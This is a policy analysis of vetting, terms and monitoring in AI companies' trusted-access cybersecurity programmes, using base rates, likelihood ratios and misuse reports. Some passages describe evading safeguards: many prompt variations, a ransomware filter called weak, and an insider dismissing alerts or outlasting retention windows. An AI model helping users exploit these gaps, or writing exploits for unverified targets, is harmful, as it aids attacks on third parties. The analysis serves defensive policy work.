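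The assessment checks applicants against a fixed list of disqualified groups, including people convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, users of illegal drugs, anyone a court has committed to a mental institution, and anyone federal agencies reasonably suspect of terrorism. Nobody interviews the applicant's friends or judges the applicant's character. A scientist who voluntarily seeks treatment for depression stays eligible, and so does one with large debts, since the FBI doesn't check credit.

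The assessment didn't exist in 2001, so the anthrax letters don't count as one of its failures. But a scientist with no criminal record and no known ties to terrorists would pass it, whatever they intended.

By 2009, officials had processed 31,349 applications and refused 192, or 0.6%. Fifty-eight of those refused appealed, and 22 won. More than one refusal in nine was therefore overturned, even though a fixed list of rules should be hard to apply wrongly.

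NSABB took the low refusal rate as a sign that laboratories were already weeding out unsuitable people before they applied, or that the prospect of an FBI check deterred them. The National Research Council thought this was possible, but that the check might instead be too lenient. It saw no way to tell which was true without knowing how many dangerous people had applied. The council's caution seems right, and it applies equally to an AI company that turns down very few applicants.

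Some laboratories, mostly federal ones, go much further. Their personnel reliability programmes, modelled on those for nuclear and chemical weapons, can include interviews with referees, reviews of medical records, credit checks, and psychological, drug and lie detector tests. Staff may also have to report their own problems and their colleagues', and go through regular reassessments.

NSABB considered making such a programme compulsory nationwide and advised against it. It found very little evidence that the extra tests could identify people who would become a threat. It also feared that the burden would drive good scientists into other fields or countries, and that cutting researchers off from their colleagues might make an insider attack more likely. Instead it recommended a stronger sense of responsibility within laboratories, which many of the people it consulted considered the best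 defence, though their view was based on experience rather than measured results. The board also had to make its recommendation without a briefing on what the Ivins investigation had revealed about personnel checks, the evidence most relevant to its question.

The National Research Council used an earlier study of lie detectors to explain why insider threats are hard to predict. In its example, ten of 10,000 employees are spies, and all take a test that is considerably more accurate than guessing. If the examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, about 1,600 loyal employees also fail. Reducing that number to about 40 lets eight spies pass. Better tests would ease this problem, but the council said no existing test was accurate enough to identify dangerous scientists.

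Wrongly refusing someone is also damaging in a small field, because there may be nobody else who can do the work. The refused scientist may stay in the same research community and hold a grievance. Managers who trust a test too much may also drop other protections. The council gives the example of a company that introduces an honesty test for new staff, stops using cameras to deter theft, and ends up with more theft than before.

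Pathogen research is in some ways the closest of the three fields to AI access. The work is dual-use, and a thief can grow more of a pathogen from a tiny sample, much as a stolen exploit can be copied. Attackers may also find what they need elsewhere, since most select agents occur in nature and many hackers can make do with open-weight models. But laboratories know the scientists they hire, whereas an AI company that admits freelance security testers has no institution to ask about them.

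### Checks at entry and afterwards

| | Financial advisers | Cleared staff | Pathogen scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check at entry | Exams and registration | Investigation of the person's past | Search of government databases |
| Known refusals | No figure in the misconduct studies | Under 4% of Defense Department decisions in a 1993 study | 192 of 31,349, before appeals |
| Known failures | New misconduct by 0.6% of advisers a year | 138 known spies who held a clearance when they began | No count |
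| Checks afterwards | Public record of disputes and penalties | Reinvestigation, reports by colleagues | Arrest alerts, database searches about every six months, full reassessment every five years |

The two government checks can keep out known criminals and perhaps discourage others from applying, but they can't do much about someone who becomes untrustworthy later. The 138 cleared spies show that this happens, but not how often it would have happened without any checks.

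Monitoring people after they are admitted has worked better in finance than in government. BrokerCheck identifies a group with five times the usual risk, while government reinvestigations passed several active spies. One reason is that customers who lose their savings tend to notice and complain, which creates a record of misconduct, whereas a government may not learn for years that someone has copied its secrets. The FBI's rechecks of pathogen scientists are more frequent than either, but they can only find what another agency has already recorded, such as an arrest.

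Misuse of a security model would often resemble espionage more than bad financial advice. A company may not know that an attacker has broken into its server, and if it does, it probably can't tell that an AI model wrote the exploit. So an approved user with no complaints against them may be honest, or may have victims who never found out whom to complain about. AI companies have one advantage over the CIA and the army's laboratories in that they can record every request a user makes to the model, but they can't see what the user does with the answer.

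## How much weight a credential deserves

A reviewer needs two numbers to work out how much a credential proves. The base rate is the share of all applicants who intend misuse. The likelihood ratio is the share of malicious applicants who hold the credential divided by the share of honest applicants who hold it. Outsiders don't know either number for any AI company's programme, so the figures in the example below are invented.

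### An illustrative example

Suppose 10,000 people apply to a trusted access programme and 20 are malicious, a base rate of 0.2%. Suppose also that 60% of honest applicants and 30% of malicious ones hold a certain certificate. The likelihood ratio is 30% divided by 60%, or 0.5. A ratio below 1 means that holding the certificate counts in an applicant's favour, a ratio above 1 means it counts against them, and a ratio of exactly 1 means it is no evidence of intent either way.

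Bayes' rule combines the two numbers. It is simplest when written with odds:

odds of malice after seeing the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Before anyone looks at certificates, the odds that an applicant is malicious are 20 to 9,980, or 1 to 499. For an applicant who holds the certificate, multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 0.5 lowers the odds to 1 to 998. For an applicant without it, the likelihood ratio is 70% divided by 40%, or 1.75, which raises the odds to about 1 to 285. The table shows the same result as counts of people.

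| | Honest | Malicious | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 9,980 | 20 | 0.20% |
| Certificate holders | 5,988 | 6 | 0.10% |
| Applicants without it | 3,992 | 14 | 0.35% |

If the developer requires the certificate, it admits 5,988 honest applicants and 6 malicious ones. The requirement lowers the malicious share of admitted applicants from 0.2% to 0.1%. It also refuses 3,992 honest applicants to stop 14 malicious ones, or about 285 honest applicants for each malicious one.

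The 99.9% honesty rate among the developer's certified users is very weak evidence for the certificate, because 99.8% of all applicants were honest, as were more than 99.6% of the people the developer refused.

The result depends heavily on the share of applicants who are malicious. If 200 of the 10,000 applicants were malicious, the same requirement would exclude 28 honest people for each malicious one. If only two were malicious, the ratio would be nearly 2,900 to one. The lie detector in the National Research Council's example had the same problem, because spies were rare.

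A check's value also depends on how many honest applicants can supply the evidence. Suppose 95% of honest applicants could pass a check and, as before, 30% of malicious ones could. It would still stop 14 attackers while refusing only 499 honest people, about 36 for each attacker stopped. A developer choosing a compulsory requirement should therefore prefer evidence that almost every real defender has. Professional certificates make a poor compulsory requirement because many good researchers never take the exams.

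A reviewer can apply Bayes' rule again for each new piece of evidence that adds something to the old. If a second document also had a likelihood ratio of 0.5 among people who already held the certificate, the odds would fall from 1 in 998 to 1 in 1,996. But a second certificate in attacking systems would probably have a ratio much closer to 1, because someone who can pass the OSCP exam can probably pass a similar one, whatever they intend. A reference from a colleague might add more, unless the colleague is an accomplice.

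### When attackers hold the credential too

If attackers obtain the certificate as often as honest applicants do, so that 60% of each group holds it, the likelihood ratio is 1. Twelve malicious applicants get in, and their share of the admitted group returns to 0.2%. The certificate requirement still keeps out eight attackers, but only because the programme admits fewer people, and the developer could have achieved the same by drawing lots for 6,000 places.

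A ratio measured today may move towards 1 once a developer publishes its requirements, because serious attackers then know which certificate to earn, buy or steal. Publication may also discourage casual attackers from applying, which would lower the base rate of attackers among applicants. Nobody could see this benefit in the applications, because the discouraged attackers would not have submitted any.

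If holders of a security certificate had only 16% lower odds of misconduct, as holders of the financial planner's title do in Florida, about 11 of the 20 attackers would have the certificate. Requiring it would lower the share of attackers from 0.2% to about 0.19%.

Attackers also differ in how much harm they do, and those with a certificate of skill may do more. In the original example, 6 of the 20 attackers are certified. Suppose that each of those six does three units of harm and each uncertified attacker does one. If the developer admits everyone, the certified attackers do 18 units of harm and the uncertified ones do 14, for a total of 32. Requiring the certificate removes only the 14 units, so it cuts the number of attackers by 70% but the harm by only 44%.

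Each mistaken approval now does an average of 3 units of damage, up from 1.6. Because the programme has also shrunk, the harm per admitted user is only about 6% lower than if the developer had let everyone in. If certified attackers were more than about three and a half times as harmful as uncertified attackers, the average certified user would be more dangerous than the average uncertified one, even though a smaller share of certified users were malicious.

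The best available data on whether a factor of three is realistic come from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking activity. The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's profile, how much the model contributed and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. The attacker's technical skill was part of the score, but its correlation with the rest of the score was only 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Removing skill from the score also left the six highest-scoring attackers in the same order.

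The more skilled attackers were only somewhat more worrying. A likely reason, given in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), is that AI now supplies much of the labour and specialist knowledge an attacker once needed. One French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, built a search engine for stolen personal data and got inside at least 14 of 42 target organisations. If a model can do that for an amateur, the certified attacker's advantage may be well below threefold.

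The risk score is a poor measure of damage, though. Guru and colleagues designed it to show which cases deserve attention. An inexperienced user who accidentally produced a dangerous exploit could score highly without meaning any harm. The study also leaves out attackers who were skilled enough to avoid detection.

A credential can also increase the damage a dishonest holder could do, by getting them a more permissive model. A dishonest tester could do far more damage with access to OpenAI's Red tier than with Blue, even with no change in skill. OpenAI accepts the general point, and its stated principle is "the more powerful or permissive the capability, the stronger the vetting".

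Whether stronger vetting helps depends on what it tests. If the developer adds a harder hacking exam, it will be giving its most dangerous model to the people best able to misuse it. The exam could still help prevent accidents, such as an unskilled tester crashing a client's systems with a powerful model. But it does nothing to offset the added risk from a malicious user. Evidence of a clean record, an authorised job or tight control of accounts is more likely to offset that risk.

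### What a refusal costs

Refusing an honest defender also does harm, so a requirement can make the world less secure even if it stops some attackers. In the original example, the developer refuses 3,992 honest people in order to stop 14 attackers. This is worthwhile only if the average attacker would have done more than 285 times as much harm as the average refused defender would have prevented.

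If each refused defender would have used the model to prevent $1,000 of damage, the requirement reduces total damage only when the average attacker it stops would have caused more than $285,000. If attackers hold the certificate as often as everyone else, the requirement stops only eight of them, and that threshold rises to $499,000.

The harm done by admitting an attacker or turning away an honest researcher depends on what that person could do without access. Admitting an attacker causes little extra damage if they could do the same job with an open-weight model, and an honest researcher loses little by staying out if they could do the same work with the public version of a model. But the public versions have become stricter. OpenAI says the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on its earlier models, and that they can cause friction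 for harmless users. As a developer restricts its public model further, honest defenders lose more by being turned away from the programme.

The average damage per attacker is hard to estimate because one attacker can account for most of it. If 13 of the 14 attackers did no harm and the other did $10 million in damage, the average would be about $714,000, and the requirement would be worth having at $1,000 per defender. If the other attacker did only $1 million in damage, the average would be about $71,000, and the requirement would do more harm than good. A developer with no record of serious cases can't tell which average is closer to the truth.

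That uncertainty is a reason to treat the tiers differently. A compulsory certificate is hard to justify for a tier that mostly helps people analyse malware and confirm flaws, since many honest people want access and an attacker gains little from it. Anthropic's decision not to require one for Defense Access fits this reasoning. A developer can reasonably demand much more at the top tier, where applicants are few and the tools could disrupt a power grid, because the harm done by one attacker could outweigh the harm of thousands of refusals. It should still demand evidence that attackers find hard to get, because a requirement with a likelihood ratio of 1 turns away the same share of attackers as of honest applicants at every tier.

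Instead of refusing applicants who lack a credential, a reviewer could use credentials to decide which applications need a closer look, or could offer uncredentialed applicants another way to earn trust.

### How to measure the real ratio

The most direct method would be to give certified and uncertified users the same access, monitor them equally closely and count how many in each group misuse it. The difficulty is that misuse is rare. In the example, 0.10% of certified users and 0.35% of uncertified ones are malicious. A standard formula gives the number of users needed in each group to detect such a difference:

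n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two misuse rates. The constant 7.85 corresponds to a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none (5% significance) and an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power), both common choices. With the unrounded rates from the example, n is about 5,700 accounts in each group, assuming the developer catches every case of misuse. Those 11,400 accounts would contain only about 26 misusers, 6 of them certified.

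Smaller differences take far more accounts to detect. Distinguishing a misuse rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2% takes about 23,500 accounts in each group. If half of OpenAI's 2,000 approved organisations had certified staff, the company would expect, at those rates, one bad organisation in that half and two in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Counting individual users rather than organisations gives a larger sample, but colleagues share the same managers, controls and hiring process, so 75 colleagues provide less information than 75 unrelated users.

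Developers also miss some misuse. If they caught half the cases in each group, they would need about 11,300 accounts per group instead of 5,700 to detect the difference in the example. More data would solve that problem, but it wouldn't help if developers caught a larger share of the misuse in one group than in the other. Suppose certified and uncertified users both misuse the model at a rate of 0.2%, and developers catch 80% of the uncertified offenders but only 40% of the certified ones, who are better at making an attack look like routine work. The recorded rates would be 0.16% and 0.08%. The certificate would appear to halve the risk even though it had no effect, and a larger study would make people more confident in that wrong result.

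False alarms cause a different error. If a monitoring system wrongly flagged one honest user in 1,000, it would flag about six honest certified users in the original example, as many as there are real attackers in that group. The recorded attacker rates would be 0.20% for certified users and 0.45% for uncertified users, so the uncertified rate would appear a little more than twice as high when it was really three and a half times as high. Someone would have to investigate each flagged account before counting it as an attacker's.

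A case-control study, a design medical researchers use for rare diseases, would save the developer from examining thousands of honest accounts. The developer would take applicants who later turned out to be malicious, draw a sample of honest applicants from the same tier, and compare how many in each group held the certificate. If the true figures were 30% of malicious applicants and 60% of honest ones, about 40 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The method still needs about 40 confirmed offenders, and it is just as likely to miss skilled offenders who escape notice.

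Developers could also count lesser violations, such as sharing an account or testing a server outside the agreed scope. If 2% of certified users and 4% of uncertified ones committed such violations, developers would need about 1,140 accounts in each group to detect the difference. However, the people who commit these violations may not be the ones who sell exploits.

None of these methods works if every user in a tier has the certificate, because there is nobody to compare them with. Defense Access could provide a comparison, since it admits people with and without certificates on the same terms. Anthropic would have to ask applicants which certificates they hold, even though it wouldn't use the answers to decide whom to admit.

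### What developers publish about banned accounts

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives a total of 11.4 million banned accounts across all its bans from January to June 2026. Users appealed 398,000 of those bans and won 42,000 appeals, or about 11%. In the previous six months, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts, and users won about 3% of 52,000 appeals.

These figures can't serve as a base rate for security applicants. They combine every reason for a ban, including using Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it. They also count accounts rather than people. According to Anthropic, the Chinese AI company Moonshot sent customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period. Thousands of bans were also reversed on appeal, so a ban alone doesn't prove misuse.

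The study by Guru and colleagues, which covers March 2025 to March 2026, is much closer to the subject because all 832 accounts were banned for violating Anthropic's rules on hacking. The researchers matched what each account did to a standard catalogue of attack techniques and found that 67% had used Claude to develop malware and about 65% to disguise files or code. The share of accounts with a risk score of medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the increase.

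But the 832 accounts were only some of those banned for hacking in that period. Guru and colleagues chose them because there was enough detail to identify the techniques. They don't report how many accounts they could have chosen from, how many honest people did similar work, or how many of the banned users had been vetted. Most of the bans probably came before Anthropic's vetting programmes began.

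In principle, a list of offenders could be used to estimate the share of malicious users who hold a credential, which is one of the two numbers in the likelihood ratio. This list has 832 accounts, about 20 times as many as the case-control study would need. But people who open accounts to commit crimes seldom provide their real names and certificates. A list of vetted users who were later banned would be far shorter but far more useful, because the developer would already have their documents.

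The study's strongest sign of a high-risk attacker may not distinguish attackers from penetration testers. That sign was the use of Claude for lateral movement, which means going from one hacked machine to others on the same network. The 54 accounts that did this had an average risk score of 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts. But they made up only 6.5% of the total, and penetration testers do the same work with permission. If 20% of honest red teams used Claude for lateral movement, the likelihood ratio would be about 0.3, so seeing it in a red team's account would make malice less likely.

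Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Some of the people involved had backgrounds that might help an application for access. One operator in a Chinese-speaking espionage group was a computing student who had interned at the security company Sangfor and was interviewing for a hacking job at another security company. An extortionist claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies they had broken into. Anthropic describes the cases as its most notable and novel, and says they aren't typical misuse. Like the convictions of security workers, they don't show how often people with such backgrounds do harm.

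The report's hacking cases involved only Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic says it found no malicious activity of this kind on Fable or Mythos. It gave Mythos only to selected organisations, but the lack of cases there is weak evidence that vetting works, because Anthropic had admitted or invited only about 200 organisations to Glasswing by June. When there are no cases among n users, a common rule of thumb puts the highest plausible rate at 3 divided by n, which here is 1.5%. That is more than seven times the base rate in the example, so vetted organisations could still be worse than ordinary applicants. This estimate also depends on Anthropic having noticed any misuse. Fable had no cases either, although it is open to the public, and Anthropic attributes this to the models' safeguards.

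Whether the biology cases count as misuse depends on the definition. Working scientists, at least one of them in what Anthropic calls "a credible institutional context", got around the company's regional restrictions to do dual-use research on subjects such as bird flu and toxins. Anthropic banned the accounts but doesn't say the scientists intended harm. A misuse rate that included them would measure something different from one that counted only attempted attacks.

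Anthropic concludes from these cases that it can safely offer its models' most advanced biology abilities only to trusted users, and that it needs information about accounts and institutions to identify those users. The cases support checking who users are, because several of these users had hidden their identity or location. They give less support to treating an institutional affiliation as proof of good purposes, because some of the research that worried Anthropic took place at real institutions.

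OpenAI's reports also consist mainly of cases. *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes banned accounts, apparently linked to Russian-speaking criminals, that had tried to build tools for stealing passwords and controlling other people's computers. It came out before Trusted Access began, so it could not compare them with that programme's vetted users. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) introduces a collection of case studies from February, including a romance scam in Cambodia that used a fake dating agency to target young men in Indonesia. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two propaganda campaigns and no hacking.

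None of these published figures separates vetted users from everyone else. Threat reports are meant to help companies and governments recognise attackers' methods, and they can do that well without rates. To show whether credentials work, a developer would have to publish, for each tier, how many users it admitted with and without a given credential, how many in each group it investigated, and how many proved to be malicious. It would also need to record stolen accounts separately, so that an attack made with a stolen password did not count against the account's honest owner. With numbers as small as today's, one year of a developer's data would probably be inconclusive, but several developers could pool their counts if they agreed on a definition of misuse.

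## What approved users promise and how it is enforced

Developers must define misuse before they can count it, and much of the definition is in the terms that approved users accept. OpenAI says its controls on access to Daybreak include "legal attestations", identity checks, account security, monitoring and limits on approved use. A user who breaks the terms can lose access. The table shows what else backs each commitment: a signature, a technical control that makes a breach harder, or monitoring that might reveal one.

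| Commitment | What backs it | What the developer takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Test systems only with permission | Signature, some monitoring | That the permission exists and covers the test |
| Avoid activities banned in every tier | Technical control, monitoring | The purpose of work that could serve either side |
| Use the model for internal work only | Signature, some technical control | Whose systems the work concerns |
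| Don't share or resell access | Technical control on accounts, signature | Who is at the keyboard |
| Apply truthfully | Signature, checks at entry | Whatever the checks don't cover |
| Let the developer keep data for review | Technical control | That exempt customers act on alerts |

### What a promise adds

Attackers are about as likely as honest users to sign the terms, so a signature hardly helps a reviewer decide whom to admit.

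A user's promise becomes useful once they have been approved. It may deter a testing firm that has a reputation to lose. The terms also define a breach in advance, so a tester who scans a neighbouring company's server can't claim that this wasn't prohibited.

A developer also doesn't have to prove a crime to remove a user who breaks the terms. Suppose someone uses a firm's account to run an exploit against a hospital, and the firm can't show that the hospital gave permission. A prosecutor would have to show who ran the exploit and what they intended, which could take years. Anthropic could act much faster, because it reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. But a user removed by mistake would depend on Anthropic's willingness to reconsider.

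Applicants also promise to apply truthfully. Anthropic's applicants can't edit an application after submitting it, and they can download a copy with the terms, so both sides have a fixed record of what the applicant said. Anthropic's September approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), ties the looser safeguards to "the cyber use cases you described". That gives Anthropic a reason to reopen a case if the user's work stops matching the description, even if the user has broken no law.

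### Permission to test

Users of both programmes promise to test only systems that they own or have permission to test. OpenAI includes this requirement in its definition of cyber abuse, which is compromising the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information system. Altering records, reading secrets and taking a server offline would all count. The definition covers dual-use work done "with malicious intent, without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization".

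The last clause covers people who have some permission but go beyond it. Suppose a shop hires a tester to attack its website and excludes the payment system from the contract. The tester finds a password on the website that also opens the payment system, and uses it to see how far an intruder could get. This is abuse under OpenAI's definition because the contract excluded the payment system, even though the tester means well and the shop might be grateful. Professional testers probably break this clause more often than the other two, since they nearly always start with a contract.

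OpenAI usually can't tell which systems a user's contract allows them to test. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) includes a sample prompt that asks for a known exploit to run a harmless command on a live server. The prompt gives only the server's address, with no evidence that the user has permission. GPT-5.5 with trusted access offered checks limited to systems the user's organisation owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the more permissive model, wrote a program to attack the address and tested it on a vulnerable test program. OpenAI acknowledges in the same article that expanding access responsibly requires more confidence about which systems users are targeting and whether the work is authorised.

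Customers can use technical controls to keep part of their promise. OpenAI advises them to specify which systems and actions are authorised and to enforce those limits with permission profiles, which restrict what the model can do as an agent. These profiles can help keep an honest tester's agent out of unauthorised systems, such as a payment system, but they don't constrain a dishonest tester, who can write any target into the profile.

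### Activities banned in every tier

Anthropic bans some uses in every tier, and permission from a system's owner doesn't seem to lift those bans. The ban on denial-of-service attacks, for example, has no exception for consent, so a company apparently couldn't use Claude to flood its own website with traffic to test whether it stays up.

Other bans depend on the user's purpose, which a filter can't detect. A red team might write a program that encrypts files on a test machine to check whether the client's alarms go off, and a criminal could use the same program for extortion. Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes getting approval under the version of Anthropic's programme that preceded the October tiers and finding the ban on writing ransomware "more of a suggestion" than a hard control. This is only one user's experience. The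 filters also block some permitted work, and Anthropic warns approved users that this may still happen to them.

### Internal use and sharing

Approved users also promise to keep the model inside their own organisation. OpenAI forbids them to resell access, build the model into a product or pass other people's requests through their account. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* defines internal use as the work of the customer's own authorised team and excludes "externally offered security services". By that definition, a firm that sells penetration tests can't use ordinary Daybreak access for its clients, even with their written permission, and needs the separate partner programme instead.

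Both companies support this promise with account settings. The looser safeguards are off by default in most organisations, and an administrator turns them on for particular staff or for a separate project. Neither company allows them in the default project or workspace, where an organisation might also be handling its own customers' requests. In Anthropic's developer console, every administrator counts towards the user limit for the two higher tiers. If an organisation exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until it removes someone.

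These settings can stop a company from adding a 76th red-team user, but they can't stop two colleagues from sharing a login. They also don't show whether an employee is scanning the company's own code or a friend's. On Anthropic's Team plan, every user gets access and an administrator can't separate internal work from other work, so no setting helps enforce the promise.

Limits on sharing access are easier to defend than limits on sharing what the model finds. Glasswing's early terms restricted partners from passing on some information, but Anthropic relaxed them in May after criticism from lawmakers and others. Reuters' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026) reported that users could now share information about threats with others who might have similar vulnerabilities. Quartz (2026) quoted a letter in which Representative Josh Gottheimer argued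 that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent risks. His objection was sound, because a confidentiality clause would have restricted honest partners the most, and a partner that finds a flaw in widely used software has to be able to tell the people who run it.

### Keeping the account secure

Most of the security conditions are meant to keep anyone else from using an approved user's access. Phishing-resistant sign-in works only on the genuine website, so a fake login page can't capture anything useful. An API key is a long password that a program uses to reach the model, and anyone who copies it can use it until it expires. Outbound network controls limit where a company's computers can send data. Single sign-on has staff log in through their employer's central system, so the employer can cut off a departing worker in one step.

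Where the table gives no date, the condition was in force at the beginning of December 2026.

| Condition | Where it applies | What backs it |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | Anthropic: Defense Access | Signature |
| Phishing-resistant sign-in | Anthropic: Red Team and Specialized Access, and Defense Access from 15 December 2026. OpenAI: its most permissive models from 1 June 2026 | Signature for organisations, technical control for OpenAI's individual users |
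| Physical security key | OpenAI: individuals, by 1 October 2026 | Technical control, loss of access |
| API keys that expire within seven days | Anthropic: Defense Access until 15 December 2026 | Technical control |
| No API keys | Anthropic: Red Team and Specialized Access, and Defense Access from 15 December 2026 | Technical control |
| Named users | Anthropic: Red Team and Specialized Access. OpenAI: organisations | Technical control on accounts, signature on who holds them |
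| Company-domain accounts, organisation-controlled devices, outbound network controls, background checks | Anthropic: Red Team and Specialized Access | Signature |
| Managed devices with malware protection | Anthropic: Specialized Access | Signature |
| Single sign-on | Anthropic: Specialized Access. OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Signature at Anthropic, an account setting at OpenAI |
| Connections only from approved network addresses | OpenAI: GPT-6 Cyber through the API, by default | Technical control |

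Anthropic's instructions on API keys are inconsistent. Red Team applicants attest that they replace their keys at least every seven days, but in the setup instructions Anthropic tells them to turn keys off. Turning them off satisfies both rules. Anthropic recommends replacing keys with Workload Identity Federation, in which the customer's own infrastructure confirms each program's identity and the program receives a temporary credential.

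The hardware key requirement is the best example of OpenAI replacing a promise with a check. OpenAI first planned to require a key from individuals on 1 September, then gave existing users until 1 October. When a user registers a key, OpenAI reads signed information about the device's model, so a login stored on a phone won't pass as a physical key. OpenAI also rejects two models of physical key. A user who later removes the last qualifying key, or switches off the account's advanced security settings, can lose access. To get it back, the user must fix the settings, repeat the identity check and go through another review.

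OpenAI's security requirements have been easier for organisations to meet. In May, the company let them attest that their single sign-on included phishing-resistant authentication instead of adopting the settings it required of individuals. This is practical because a large company already has its own login system and can't easily replace it for one supplier. But organisations can also get access to the more dangerous tier, so a false or outdated attestation could do more harm.

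For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI adds a control that doesn't depend on the customer's promises. API requests must normally come from network addresses that the customer has registered. This stops a thief from using a copied key on an outside network, but it doesn't stop an employee from misusing the key on the company's own network.

### Background checks at second hand

Anthropic leaves its most direct check on intent to the employer, accepting an attestation that background checks took place. The employer decides how many years and which countries to search, and whether an old conviction matters. One firm might interview former managers, while another buys a cheap online search of criminal records. Both could honestly sign the attestation, because the published condition is just "background checks".

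Anthropic can verify some of the other conditions itself, such as whether a workspace accepts API keys, how many people have access and which email domain they use. It can't see from its own systems whether a customer manages its laptops properly, what the customer's firewall blocks or what a screening company found about a new tester. For these it would need outside evidence, such as a dated screening policy, confirmation from the company that ran the checks, or an auditor's report that covers hiring.

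Developers have good reasons to leave the checks to employers, who can question applicants in person and follow up strange answers. A developer that collected criminal records on thousands of testers would create a store of sensitive data that could be stolen, and would have to comply with different privacy laws in each country. But an employer can truthfully attest to a check that failed to catch a dishonest employee. DigitalMint says it ran background checks, so it could have signed Anthropic's statement in good faith while Angelo Martino was betraying its clients.

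The attestation would be more useful if firms had to describe what each check involved. Anthropic could ask for the date of each person's last check and the records it covered, without asking for the results. A firm that had checked nobody since 2015 would then have to admit it or give false details, which are easier to expose than a vague assurance.

### Monitoring and confidential work

To detect misuse, a developer has to look at what users do, often over many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. Each attempt might look like a clumsy question, and the pattern is visible only when someone looks at them together. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and answers from its Mythos and Fable models for 30 days. It also requires data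 retention for everyone in the Cyber Verification Program who doesn't have an exemption.

By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it. Each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

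Keeping conversations for thirty days is enough to connect a series of probing requests, but many attacks are discovered much later. Peter Williams stole exploits for three years before he was caught. If a company discovers in June that someone broke into its network in January, and nothing in the attacker's account was flagged at the time, the provider will have deleted the attacker's conversations.

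Even 30 days is too long for some customers. A penetration test produces a list of ways into the client's systems, sometimes with working passwords, and the client's contract may forbid the tester from sharing it. A developer's store of such records would also attract attackers. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, businesses objected that they would have to rewrite contracts and notify all their customers that another company was holding their data. Some must also follow rules on who may read particular documents, such as privileged legal material.

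Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, an earlier application form, excluded organisations with zero data retention, under which the developer stores no prompts or answers. The current rules let an organisation with an exemption use every model in the programme without retention, but only for internal work. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a similar temporary exemption for Fable. Real-time classifiers still screen those customers' traffic, and Anthropic can withdraw the exemption in response to misuse.

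Anthropic's longer-term answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it developed with more than 100 customers but had not made generally available by early December. The customer can store the records in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of these records for signs of serious misuse or stolen passwords and send any alerts to the customer. The customer's staff investigate, so nobody at Anthropic has to read the records.

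OpenAI's usual practice is similar. It stores monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default and lets approved customers exclude the content of their conversations from them. Those customers are responsible for making sure their own users follow the rules. The companies differed more over their strongest models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted Anthropic's 30-day rule with OpenAI's belief that it could serve its most advanced models to businesses without keeping their data.

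OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing, the system behind that belief. Automated software looks for patterns across related requests, while the content stays in storage the customer controls or is encrypted with keys only the customer holds. If the software finds a problem, the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI gets only its category and severity. A customer who appeals can show OpenAI the conversation. OpenAI generally requires this system for API projects that use GPT-6 Cyber without data retention. OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a particular customer, after written notice, to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read content that classifiers have flagged.

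| | Ordinary retention | Anthropic's customer-held records | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the content | The developer, usually for 30 days | The customer, if it chooses | The customer, or OpenAI without the keys |
| Who receives an alert | The developer | The customer | The customer in full, OpenAI in outline |
| Who can read a flagged conversation | The developer's approved reviewers | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, and OpenAI if the customer shares it |

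Sending alerts to the customer works well against someone who has stolen a password, because the customer also wants to catch the thief. It works badly when the culprit is the person who handles the alerts, since they can dismiss one as a routine test. Williams, for example, handled Trenchant's investigation. A customer can reduce this risk by sending alerts to someone outside the team that uses the model, such as an internal auditor, but alerting any of the staff is useless if the whole company is a front for criminals.

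OpenAI's outline gives the developer an independent warning, but an honest red team would set off warnings constantly, because "exploit development, high severity" describes its ordinary work. OpenAI can't tell that work from an attack without the conversation, so it must either tolerate many suspicious signals or press the customer for an explanation. Pressing the customer could work, since the terms give OpenAI a reason to ask and it can suspend a firm that refuses to answer.

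### Firms that work for clients

A security firm that seeks Anthropic's approval for a service to clients must also accept the Cyber Defender Partner Addendum. In a managed service, the firm's staff must review everything before the client receives it. Anthropic treats serving clients without approval as a breach of the terms and grounds for removal, even if the work is harmless.

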